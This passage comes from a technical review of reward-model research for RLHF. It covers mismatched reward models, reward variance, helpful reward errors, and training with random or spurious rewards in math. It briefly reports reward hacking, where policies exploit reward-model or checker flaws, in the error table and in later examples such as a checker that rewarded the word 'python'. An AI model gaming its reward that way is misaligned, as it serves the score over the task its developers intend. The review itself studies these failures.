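Variance predicted the gain well in the main experiment but much less well in the variants. With only six reward models, a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy together predicted the gain better in every case. Variance more reliably predicted the score that the policy was trained to raise, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98, as the theory would suggest.

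The negative correlations for accuracy come largely from the altered ArmoRM, which was built to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly. On the policy's outputs, the five trained reward models ranked in the same order for variance as for accuracy, so the main experiment cannot show which of the two made the matched reward models better. The size of the variance effect is also doubtful, because variance halved between the most and the least matched reward model, which changes the theoretical minimum training time by only about a quarter.

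A mismatch does not always reduce reward variance. In one variant, the SFT data also came from UltraFeedback, so the policy wrote more like the models whose answers the reward models had seen. Reward variance was almost the same after training the reward model on 100% policy outputs (0.755) as after training it on none (0.746), but accuracy on the policy's outputs still fell from 70.2% to 56.7%.

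### Different reward models for different policies

To test whether the best reward model depends on the policy, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the increase in true quality after two epochs of RLOO, measured by ArmoRM on a normalized scale, with the best result for each policy in bold.

| Policy | GRM (Gemma 2, 2B) | GRM (Llama 3.2, 3B) | Tulu (Llama 3, 8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
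|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, SFT | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.140 | **0.167** | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | **0.099** | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three of the four reward models were the best for at least one policy, although some of the leads are within the variation between runs. For all four Llama policies, the best reward model was also built on a Llama model. This does not support the idea that a mismatch in model family helps, but it is not clear evidence that a mismatch hurts, because the Llama-based reward models were also the most accurate on these policies' outputs.

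High reward variance does not guarantee the largest gain in true quality. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its own scores rose the most in training, as the theory predicts. But it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and true quality rose least for four of the six. With the SFT version of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, RM-Gemma's score rose by 0.870 and true quality by 0.243. With the Llama-based GRM, the reward model's score rose by less than half as much, but true quality rose by 0.272.

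For Pythia-1B, the two GRM reward models were equally accurate on the policy's outputs, at 70.0%. The Gemma-based one had lower variance (0.405 compared with 0.528) but trained the better policy, with a gain of 0.176 compared with 0.148. The difference was larger with GRPO, where the Gemma-based model produced a gain of 0.131 and the other 0.067. Neither variance nor overall accuracy can explain this result. The kinds of mistake a reward model makes may also matter, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines them.

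### The "accuracy paradox"

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that more accurate reward models do not always train better policies. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models used Longformer, a network designed for long texts, and judged whether answers were relevant, factual or complete. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, from 2 to more than 5,000. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

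The researchers then ran PPO with these reward models, stopping a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models, but leave it to later work to test how well the reward models generalize.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, evaluated the final policies. They were hardly better than the most accurate reward models used in training, and their mistakes could easily change the order of similar policies. The researchers also picked the best results from a grid of reward models and numbers of policy-training steps. If a grid contained 20 reward models that were equally good for training policies, the most accurate one would come first only one time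 in 20, and the winner would usually be neither the most nor the least accurate.

Reward variance might explain part of the result, but the evidence is mixed. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. These figures measure variation over the course of training, while the theory is about how much rewards vary among answers to the same prompt at the start. All the reward models were trained on the same dataset, so the study does not test a mismatch in training data.

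### Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because the output it scores highest is the best of the candidates.

In the example with three summaries, both reward models select A whenever it is one of the two candidates. When the candidates are B and C, the accurate reward model selects B, and the one with larger gaps selects C. Average quality with best-of-2 is therefore 0.44 for the accurate reward model and 0.22 for the one with larger gaps. After an ordinary policy-gradient update, average quality is higher with the larger-gap reward model.

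Reward variance therefore cannot explain any of Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 results, including the human preference for the Spanish reward model's choices in English dialogue. It cannot explain Hong and colleagues' results either, because their reward models only picked the best and worst of four answers for DPO. If a mismatched reward model really was better in these experiments, it must have ranked the candidates better, at least near the top.

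The distinction may help to explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results well but PPO results poorly. Low variance on the Tulu policy's outputs could have held back the Llama-based reward models in PPO. Reward hacking is an equally plausible cause. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-n with a small Llama policy, but under PPO two of them soon made the policy worse because it exploited their flaws. (The "variance" in that title refers to a reward model's uncertainty about a score, not to the spread of its scores over different outputs.)

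### Whether variance could explain the PPO results

In the language evidence, reward variance could matter only for Wu and colleagues' PPO results, which include the unexpected success of the Vietnamese reward model. However, no one appears to have published measurements of how much these reward models' scores vary across each policy's outputs.

The KL divergences are indirect evidence about reward variance, because the two are proportional under the previous section's normal model when β is the same. The reward models' average divergences differed by a factor of about 3.5, which would imply the same ratio of variances. But the normal model assumes that training reaches the exact solution of its objective, and these short runs probably did not. Variance also showed little sign of depending on whether the languages matched, since matched and mismatched reward models moved most of the policies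 about equally far.

A more recent measurement also suggests that a reward model's scores don't necessarily vary less when the language changes. *CroCo* (2026) used a reward model trained on English preferences to score answers in several languages by two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. For each model, the standard deviation of the scores was similar across languages. This suggests that an English reward model can separate answers in other languages about as well as English ones, although each standard deviation covers a whole language and so may include differences between prompts. There was no matched reward model for comparison, so the results don't show whether the English model separates the answers better than a matched one would.

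Researchers could settle the question without training any policies. They would have each of the six SFT models write ten summaries of each of 500 articles, then score all 30,000 summaries with all six reward models on a common scale. If variance explains why some mismatched reward models did better under PPO, their scores should have higher variance than the matched model's on the same policy's outputs. Their advantage should also shrink if the researchers repeat the training with scores rescaled separately for each prompt, as in GRPO.

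## Reward errors that help the policy learn

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but Shang and colleagues show that these errors affect training differently. Some mislead the policy or slow it down, some hardly matter, and a few help it find excellent outputs sooner than the true reward would. If mismatched reward models make more of these helpful errors than matched ones, that could explain why they sometimes train better policies.

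### Which errors matter

As described earlier, an output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, meaning its score minus the policy's average score. The effect of a wrong score therefore depends on how likely the output is and on whether the score is above or below the average. Shang and colleagues distinguish five cases:

| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
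| A poor output outscores the best one | The policy can learn to write it | Harmful: reward hacking |
| A poor output gets a middling score | It is more likely than the best output | Harmful: the policy lingers on it |
| An output gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | It is not the best output | Benign |
| An improbable output gets a wrong score | Training is short enough | Benign |
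| A mediocre output gets a low score | It is more likely than the best output and not too similar to it | Beneficial: the policy does not linger on it |

Reward errors are benign for outputs that score below the average, because these outputs generally lose probability whether their scores are slightly too low or far too low. The average score only rises during training, so an output that starts below it stays below it.

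The case of improbable outputs needs more care. Suppose two rewards differ, by at most one point, only on a set of rare outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that policies trained on the two rewards stay close up to time T if the set's starting probability is small enough. In the simplest version of their setting, the limit is

2ε / e^(10T)

where ε is the largest difference allowed between the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of outputs. With ε = 0.1 and T = 1, the rare outputs may have a total probability of about nine in a million. With T = 2, the limit is more than 20,000 times lower, so the guarantee is useful only for short training.

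Longer or stronger optimization can make errors on rare outputs harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact calculation with five outputs, whose average true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs, stronger optimization first raised the average true reward to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. The true reward fell from the start when the proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common.

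Random errors that average to zero are also fairly harmless. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, such noise leaves the average update unchanged and adds variance that shrinks as the number of samples grows. But a trained reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same text, so sampling that text again does not average the error out.

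### An example with three outputs

Suppose a policy can write a poor, a mediocre or an excellent answer to a prompt. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0.

| | Poor | Mediocre | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability × advantage, true reward | −0.123 | 0.115 | 0.008 |
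| Probability × advantage, proxy | −0.006 | −0.004 | 0.010 |

With the true reward, the average score is 0.205. The mediocre answer has a smaller advantage than the excellent one, but it is 39 times as likely, so its logit grows 14 times as fast. With the proxy, only the excellent answer's logit grows.

The benefit takes time to appear. The next table shows the calculation continued numerically for this reference, assuming a separate logit for each answer and exact gradients.

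| Time | Excellent answer, true reward | Average quality, true reward | Excellent answer, proxy | Average quality, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 1.4% | 0.21 |
| 80 | 0.4% | 0.49 | 90% | 0.92 |

When trained with the true reward, the policy quickly moves from poor answers to mediocre ones. It then almost stops learning, because nearly everything it writes gets the same score. The probability of the excellent answer falls to about 0.3% before it recovers, and reaches 50% at roughly time 700, compared with about time 71 with the proxy.

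However, the policy trained on the true reward performs better until about time 70, so a developer who stopped training before then would see only the harm from the reward error.

Initial reward variance is higher with the true reward (0.065) than with the proxy (0.010), so it does not explain the proxy's eventual success. Training with the true reward fails later, when the policy settles on one answer and the variance collapses. Shang and colleagues point out the same pattern in their general result.

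### What the proof covers

The theorem of Shang and colleagues compares how long the policy takes to get close to the best output under each reward. Let p be the best output's starting probability. The time is at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with the true reward, and at most another constant times 1/p with the proxy. The proven ratio between the two times therefore grows without limit as p shrinks, but it grows slowly, doubling only when p becomes about 8,000 times smaller.

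The proof makes three main simplifications:

- There is only one prompt, so learning on one prompt cannot affect another.
- The policy is a linear softmax, in which each output has fixed features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. A neural network's features change during training.
- Training follows the exact gradient in extremely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs.

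The proof also leaves out the KL penalty and applies only when the policy already writes the mediocre output at least 88% of the time. The policy in the example above writes it less often than that.

Simulations by Shang and colleagues suggest that the effect is more general. They gave the best of five outputs a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the other three −1. The policy initially produced the mediocre output 50% of the time and the best one 5%, 10% or 15% of the time. When trained on the true rewards, it first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. When the researchers changed that output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The difference was largest when the best output started at 5%, and the pattern also appeared with sampled gradients.

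These errors can help a policy learn faster, but if optimization runs to completion, no proxy can beat the true reward on the training objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the loss from a proxy in that case and show that its effect grows exponentially as developers weaken the KL penalty.

### Similar outputs can reverse the effect

In the main theorem, the outputs have unrelated features, so an update to one output does not directly change another's logit. Shang and colleagues also consider the case where the mediocre and best outputs share features. Raising the mediocre output's logit then raises the best output's too, and the policy no longer stalls. If the two are similar enough, giving the mediocre output a low score is harmful, because every update that lowers its logit also lowers the best output's, and the policy may never learn to write the best output.

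If the features point in opposite directions, the stall lasts longer. In some cases, a policy trained on the true reward never gets past the mediocre output.

A language model's mediocre and excellent outputs may often be similar. A mediocre summary and an excellent one of the same article share much of their content and wording, and the policy uses the same parameters to write both. A reward model that underrates the mediocre summary might therefore teach the policy to avoid what the two have in common. Underrating the mediocre output is more likely to help when the two outputs take different approaches, such as a vague refusal and a full answer.

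### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used the theory to change how they measure a reward model's accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the reward model scores the worse output below the average for the policy's own outputs. They estimate that average from ten samples per prompt. Another version gives more weight to pairs of outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

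They tested these measures by training four policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth, and they ran every combination three times. The table shows how well three measures ranked the 13 reward models by how much they increased the policy's true quality. The values are Spearman correlations calculated for this reference from the published results, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means an unrelated one.

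| Policy | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies but made almost no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with another dataset, another ground truth and a GPT judge, but they call reward model evaluation an open problem. Weighting pairs by their probability did not consistently help.

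For both Llama policies, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest gain. The reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy produced a gain 18% smaller for the 1B policy and 26% smaller for the 3B policy. For OLMo, however, choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave a slightly worse result than choosing by ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts poorly predicted how good the trained policy would be, and for OLMo the relationship was almost reversed. Shang and colleagues relabeled the benchmark's pairs with ArmoRM, so a different standard of quality cannot explain this. They conclude that developers should test reward models on prompts close to those they will use in training. Malik and colleagues likewise found with PPO that a high benchmark score did not guarantee a good policy.

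One reward model, built on InternLM2 1.8B, had opposite effects on two policies. It gave OLMo the largest gain of the 13 reward models, 0.281, but lowered the smaller Llama policy's true quality by 1.945. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama policy's answers to the original ones only 0.9% of the time. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy was still about 85% for both policies, so neither measure of accuracy reflected whatever the Llama policy had learned to exploit.

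### Rewarding partly correct answers

The theory also applies when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues added two formatting requirements to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave an answer half a point for each requirement it met, while the other gave it one point only if it met both.

In one experiment, answers had to start with a verb, which was easy, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, which was hard. The policy learned only the easy requirement when the reward gave half points for meeting one of the two, but it could learn both when the reward was all-or-nothing. When the two requirements were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work. Llama and OLMo policies gave similar results.

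The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. In the verb-and-alphabet experiment, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither requirement. A policy that almost never writes a fully correct answer gets almost no reward to learn from. In further experiments with other requirements, half points taught the policy both requirements even though one was much easier, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which starting with partial rewards and switching to all-or-nothing ones later worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

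### Earlier work on rewards that differ from the goal

Researchers had long known that the best reward for training a limited learner can differ from the designer's goal. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a framework for this, which the three developed further with Jonathan Sorg. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average "fitness", their term for the designer's goal. The candidates include a reward that directly measures fitness, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one.

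In their first experiment, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes of food. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. Fitness was the number of times it ate. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, and the best one also rewarded the hungry animal when a box was half open, before it had eaten. Animals with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes. Those with the best reward based on fitness alone mostly waited beside one box and ate less over their lifetimes.

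In a variant, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward again encouraged opening boxes, so the animal already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared.

Sorg (2011) named the general problem in *The Optimal Reward Problem* and applied it to "bounded agents", whose abilities are limited. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that such an agent may do poorly at a task if it optimizes the task's own reward, but learn the task if it optimizes a different one. In the three-output example, the limitation is that the learning algorithm gives more weight to common outputs than to rare ones.

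A related method, reward shaping, gives a learner extra rewards for progress towards its goal. Badly chosen ones can backfire. In slides about the method, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles. The cyclist earned a reward for moving towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

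γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, a path that returns to its starting state earns no net extra reward, because the gains and losses in potential cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which policy is best, and that no other kind of addition can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment. Adding this reward can also greatly shorten learning. Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that the method has the same effect as giving the learner better initial estimates of each action's value.

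Potential-based shaping cannot explain the beneficial errors that Shang and colleagues describe. Without discounting, the rewards it adds while a language model writes sum to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt, so they cannot change the ranking of answers the way underrating a mediocre answer does. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) discusses rewards without this restriction, which can speed up learning even if they change which policy is best in theory.

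### Do mismatched reward models make more helpful errors?

Singh and colleagues found their useful reward by searching through thousands of candidates. A developer who borrows a reward model from another language does no such search, so any helpful errors would be accidental. To help the policy learn, the reward model would have to underrate likely, mediocre outputs while still giving excellent ones high scores. If the mismatch only made its scores less reliable, the reward model would also give some poor outputs middling scores, which slows learning.

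No published study appears to have counted these errors in matched and mismatched reward models, but the results of Shang and colleagues allow a partial check for model families. Six of the 13 reward models used Llama as their base model, as did two of the policies, and the other seven used other families. The table gives averages calculated for this reference.

| | Llama-based reward models | Other reward models |
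|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| Share of these errors that harm-aware accuracy forgives, 3B Llama policy | 45% | 44% |
| Share of these errors that harm-aware accuracy forgives, 1B Llama policy | 21% | 18% |

The mismatched reward models did not make more of the forgivable errors than the matched ones, and the policies trained with them did not improve more. For the 3B policy, the average gain in true quality was 0.29 with matched (Llama-based) reward models and 0.28 with mismatched ones. For the 1B policy, it was 0.39 for both groups, excluding the InternLM model. The ground truth, ArmoRM, is also based on Llama, which may favour the matched group.

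This check cannot distinguish beneficial errors from benign ones. Harm-aware accuracy does not penalize any error below the policy's average, and most of those errors may be benign. The pairs also came from other models, so they may not include the mediocre outputs that each policy tends to produce. Finally, the check compares model families, whereas most of the surprising results came from a change of language.

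Beneficial errors act through gradient training, which best-of-n does not use, so they, like reward variance, cannot explain most of those results. In the three-output example, best-of-64 gives an average quality of 0.74 with the true reward and 0.58 with the proxy. The proxy does worse because the excellent answer is missing from the 64 candidates about half the time, and the proxy then does not distinguish a mediocre answer from a poor one.

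The Vietnamese reward model's success under PPO is a better candidate, but the timing fits poorly. In the example, underrating the mediocre answer makes the policy change more slowly at first and leaves it behind until late in training. Wu and colleagues' PPO runs were short, and the Vietnamese reward model was among those that moved the policies furthest.

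## Gains that do not come from what the reward says

In the explanations so far, a policy improves because its reward model's scores carry some information about quality. But in some experiments on mathematics, policies improved almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones. A random reward is the extreme case of a mismatched reward model, because its scores are unrelated to the outputs. If a policy can improve with random rewards, part of its gain from any mismatched reward model may also come from something other than the information in the scores.

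### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each earned a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers varied only the rule for earning a 1. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

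| A solution earns the reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the original model's most common one | 27.1 |
| its answer is the original model's most common one, using only problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced 74% of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% affected how fast the policy improved more than how much it improved.

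Other model families responded differently. OLMo 2 models improved substantially with correct answers but hardly changed with random or wrong ones, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder competition, the random reward added 10.2 points and correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

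Rewarding wrong answers can still teach a model something useful, because many wrong answers follow from mostly sound reasoning and a solution must state a clear final answer to earn any reward. Gains from the random reward are harder to explain. Most of the solutions it rewards may be correct, but GRPO also makes the unrewarded solutions to the same problem less likely, and most of those are correct too.

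### A habit that a prompt can also produce

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code.

To test whether reasoning in Python improves accuracy, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Python does not fully explain the gains from training, because accuracy on MATH-500 rose just as much when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python as when they rewarded wrong answers without that condition.

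The starting score was also unusually easy to raise. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, made the untrained model much less accurate. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its accuracy without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple prompting before researchers credit it with better reasoning.

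### How clipping could give a random reward a direction

Random rewards reinforce a habit as often as they discourage it, so on average they should leave it unchanged. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the policy, disturbs this balance.

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of outputs, and made eight in this experiment. For each token in the batch, it calculates

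ratio = current probability / probability when the model wrote the batch

The algorithm clips this ratio to a range, here 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token's ratio rises above 1.2 in a rewarded output, or falls below 0.8 in an unrewarded one, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while a token's probability stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its earlier value. Above that range only downward pushes remain, and below it only upward ones, so clipping pulls the token back towards its earlier probability. A common token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push it up but never down. A rare token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so a rise of just over 0.004 triggers a downward push. Over many updates, this could move probability from rare tokens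 to common ones and strengthen the model's existing tendencies, such as writing Python.

When the researchers switched clipping off, or made only one update per batch so that the ratio stayed at 1, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. But these runs were erratic, and some improved by chance. Shao and colleagues first called the mechanism a conjecture, then presented it as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

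In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They also prove that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the update is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The bias could still matter despite its smaller size, because random pushes largely cancel over time while a bias accumulates. After n updates, random steps of size 17 add up to about 17 × √n, while steps of size 1 in a constant direction add up to n. The bias would catch up after about 290 updates, which is within the length of these runs. However, 17 is only a minimum, and the correction may not always point the same way.

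Chen and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation. Over repeated runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping off and sometimes got worse with it on, the reverse of the earlier result. Clipping made the outputs less varied, but accuracy could rise whether variety increased or decreased. The two teams used different prompts, which matters a great deal for this model. Chen and colleagues also describe experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit, but those experiments used a learning rate five times lower and much shorter answers.

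### Memorized benchmarks

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave two models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. They compared MATH-500 with a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed the problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
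| LiveMathBench: completed the problem word for word | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: gave the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen's training data almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 problems. Contamination alone does not show that random rewards work by bringing back memorized answers, so the researchers also trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Training with random rewards was unstable, and the small gains on five-step calculations faded on ten-step ones.

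This supports the contamination explanation, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. A long calculation with random numbers needs precise arithmetic, and writing code without running it may help less with that than with a competition problem.

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for memorization inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers then selected questions that Qwen had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. When they restored the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change did not affect accuracy on LiveMathBench.

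The method counts every newly correct answer as memorized, although a better habit could also have corrected the answer. In a more selective test, the researchers weakened the suspect part of the network only when a detector flagged a question. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and changed nothing on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. Memory seems to explain some of the gain, but the other 109 answers could come from better habits or from memories stored elsewhere.

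### What the starting model can already do

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. They conclude that contamination cannot explain the improvements, but report that both the Llama model's base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

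Their theory explains stability better than improvement. Suppose n of G solutions are correct. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, a perfect checker would give the correct solutions a total advantage of

n × (G − n) / G

A random reward gives correct solutions zero push on average, so it loses all the push that an accurate reward would give them. With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The smaller loss may make a strong model's training steadier, but the average push towards correct answers is still zero.

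Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the outputs' quality from the effect of the model that learns from them. They took two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. They trained each version on its own stored outputs and on the other's, with identical random rewards. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

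| Outputs used for training | Gain of the earlier version | Gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Written by the later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from the same outputs and rewards, so the number of correct solutions in the data cannot be the only factor. However, nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points came from one run, in which the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0% using the earlier version's outputs. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average.

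Mao and colleagues propose training with random rewards as a way to find out what a model can already almost do. Early OLMo versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards but little with random ones, and versions from the last stage of pretraining could improve greatly with either. A generator produced the problems, so memorized answers cannot explain all of these gains.

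In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had neither a problem to solve nor an informative reward, so training must have made existing abilities easier to use.

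### Rewards that are only partly random

A mismatched reward model is usually somewhere between a correct reward and a random one. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi describe the strength of the remaining signal as

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss, whatever the coin's probability of giving a reward. When J is 0, theory predicts random drift. When J is positive, random errors should mostly slow learning.

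Policies can improve despite many such errors. In a study by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With no reversals, it reached 75.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. A mismatched reward model could be much less accurate than a matched one and still train a policy about as good, if its extra errors are random and the policy is robust to them.

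Reward errors are more dangerous when the policy can trigger them. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training with a correct checker. Shao and colleagues rewarded the same word and improved Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, where answers with code were more often right. The same reward error can therefore help or ruin a policy, depending on whether answers with the rewarded feature tend to be correct.

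### How much of this applies to mismatched reward models

These experiments used simple rules to reward answers in mathematics and related tasks. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues used learned reward models in their language experiments and added a KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues left out. Gupta and Joshi mostly exclude learned preference models from their review. Whether random rewards would improve a summarization policy is unknown.

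Best-of-n does not train the policy, and choosing at random among 64 outputs gives the same distribution as generating one, so a random choice has an expected win rate of 50% against the SFT model if both use the same sampling settings. The gains from mismatched reward models on summaries must therefore come from their scores, as must any real advantage of the Spanish reward model in English dialogue.

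PPO also uses clipping, so it could produce gains of this kind. Such gains would raise win rates for matched and mismatched reward models alike, which could help explain why the PPO averages for summaries were so close. They could explain why one reward model beats another only if the winner also moves the policy further. The Vietnamese reward model moved the policies furthest on average, so these gains may have contributed to its success.

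Two earlier results suggest that such gains are not universal. PPO had almost no effect on dialogue, so training alone did not improve that policy. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model trained on reversed preferences barely changed the Tulu policy's score, so nearly all of the gain from matched reward models depended on the content of the reward. But Tulu is built on Llama, and random rewards seldom help Llama models.

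This problem is more likely to affect the advantage that Huang and colleagues found for German training questions, because their main experiment used a Qwen2.5 model and a benchmark older than the model. The rewards were correct, but German questions may have been better at bringing out habits the model already had. A similar result with SmolLM3 makes it less likely that the advantage is peculiar to Qwen.

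### Controls for future studies

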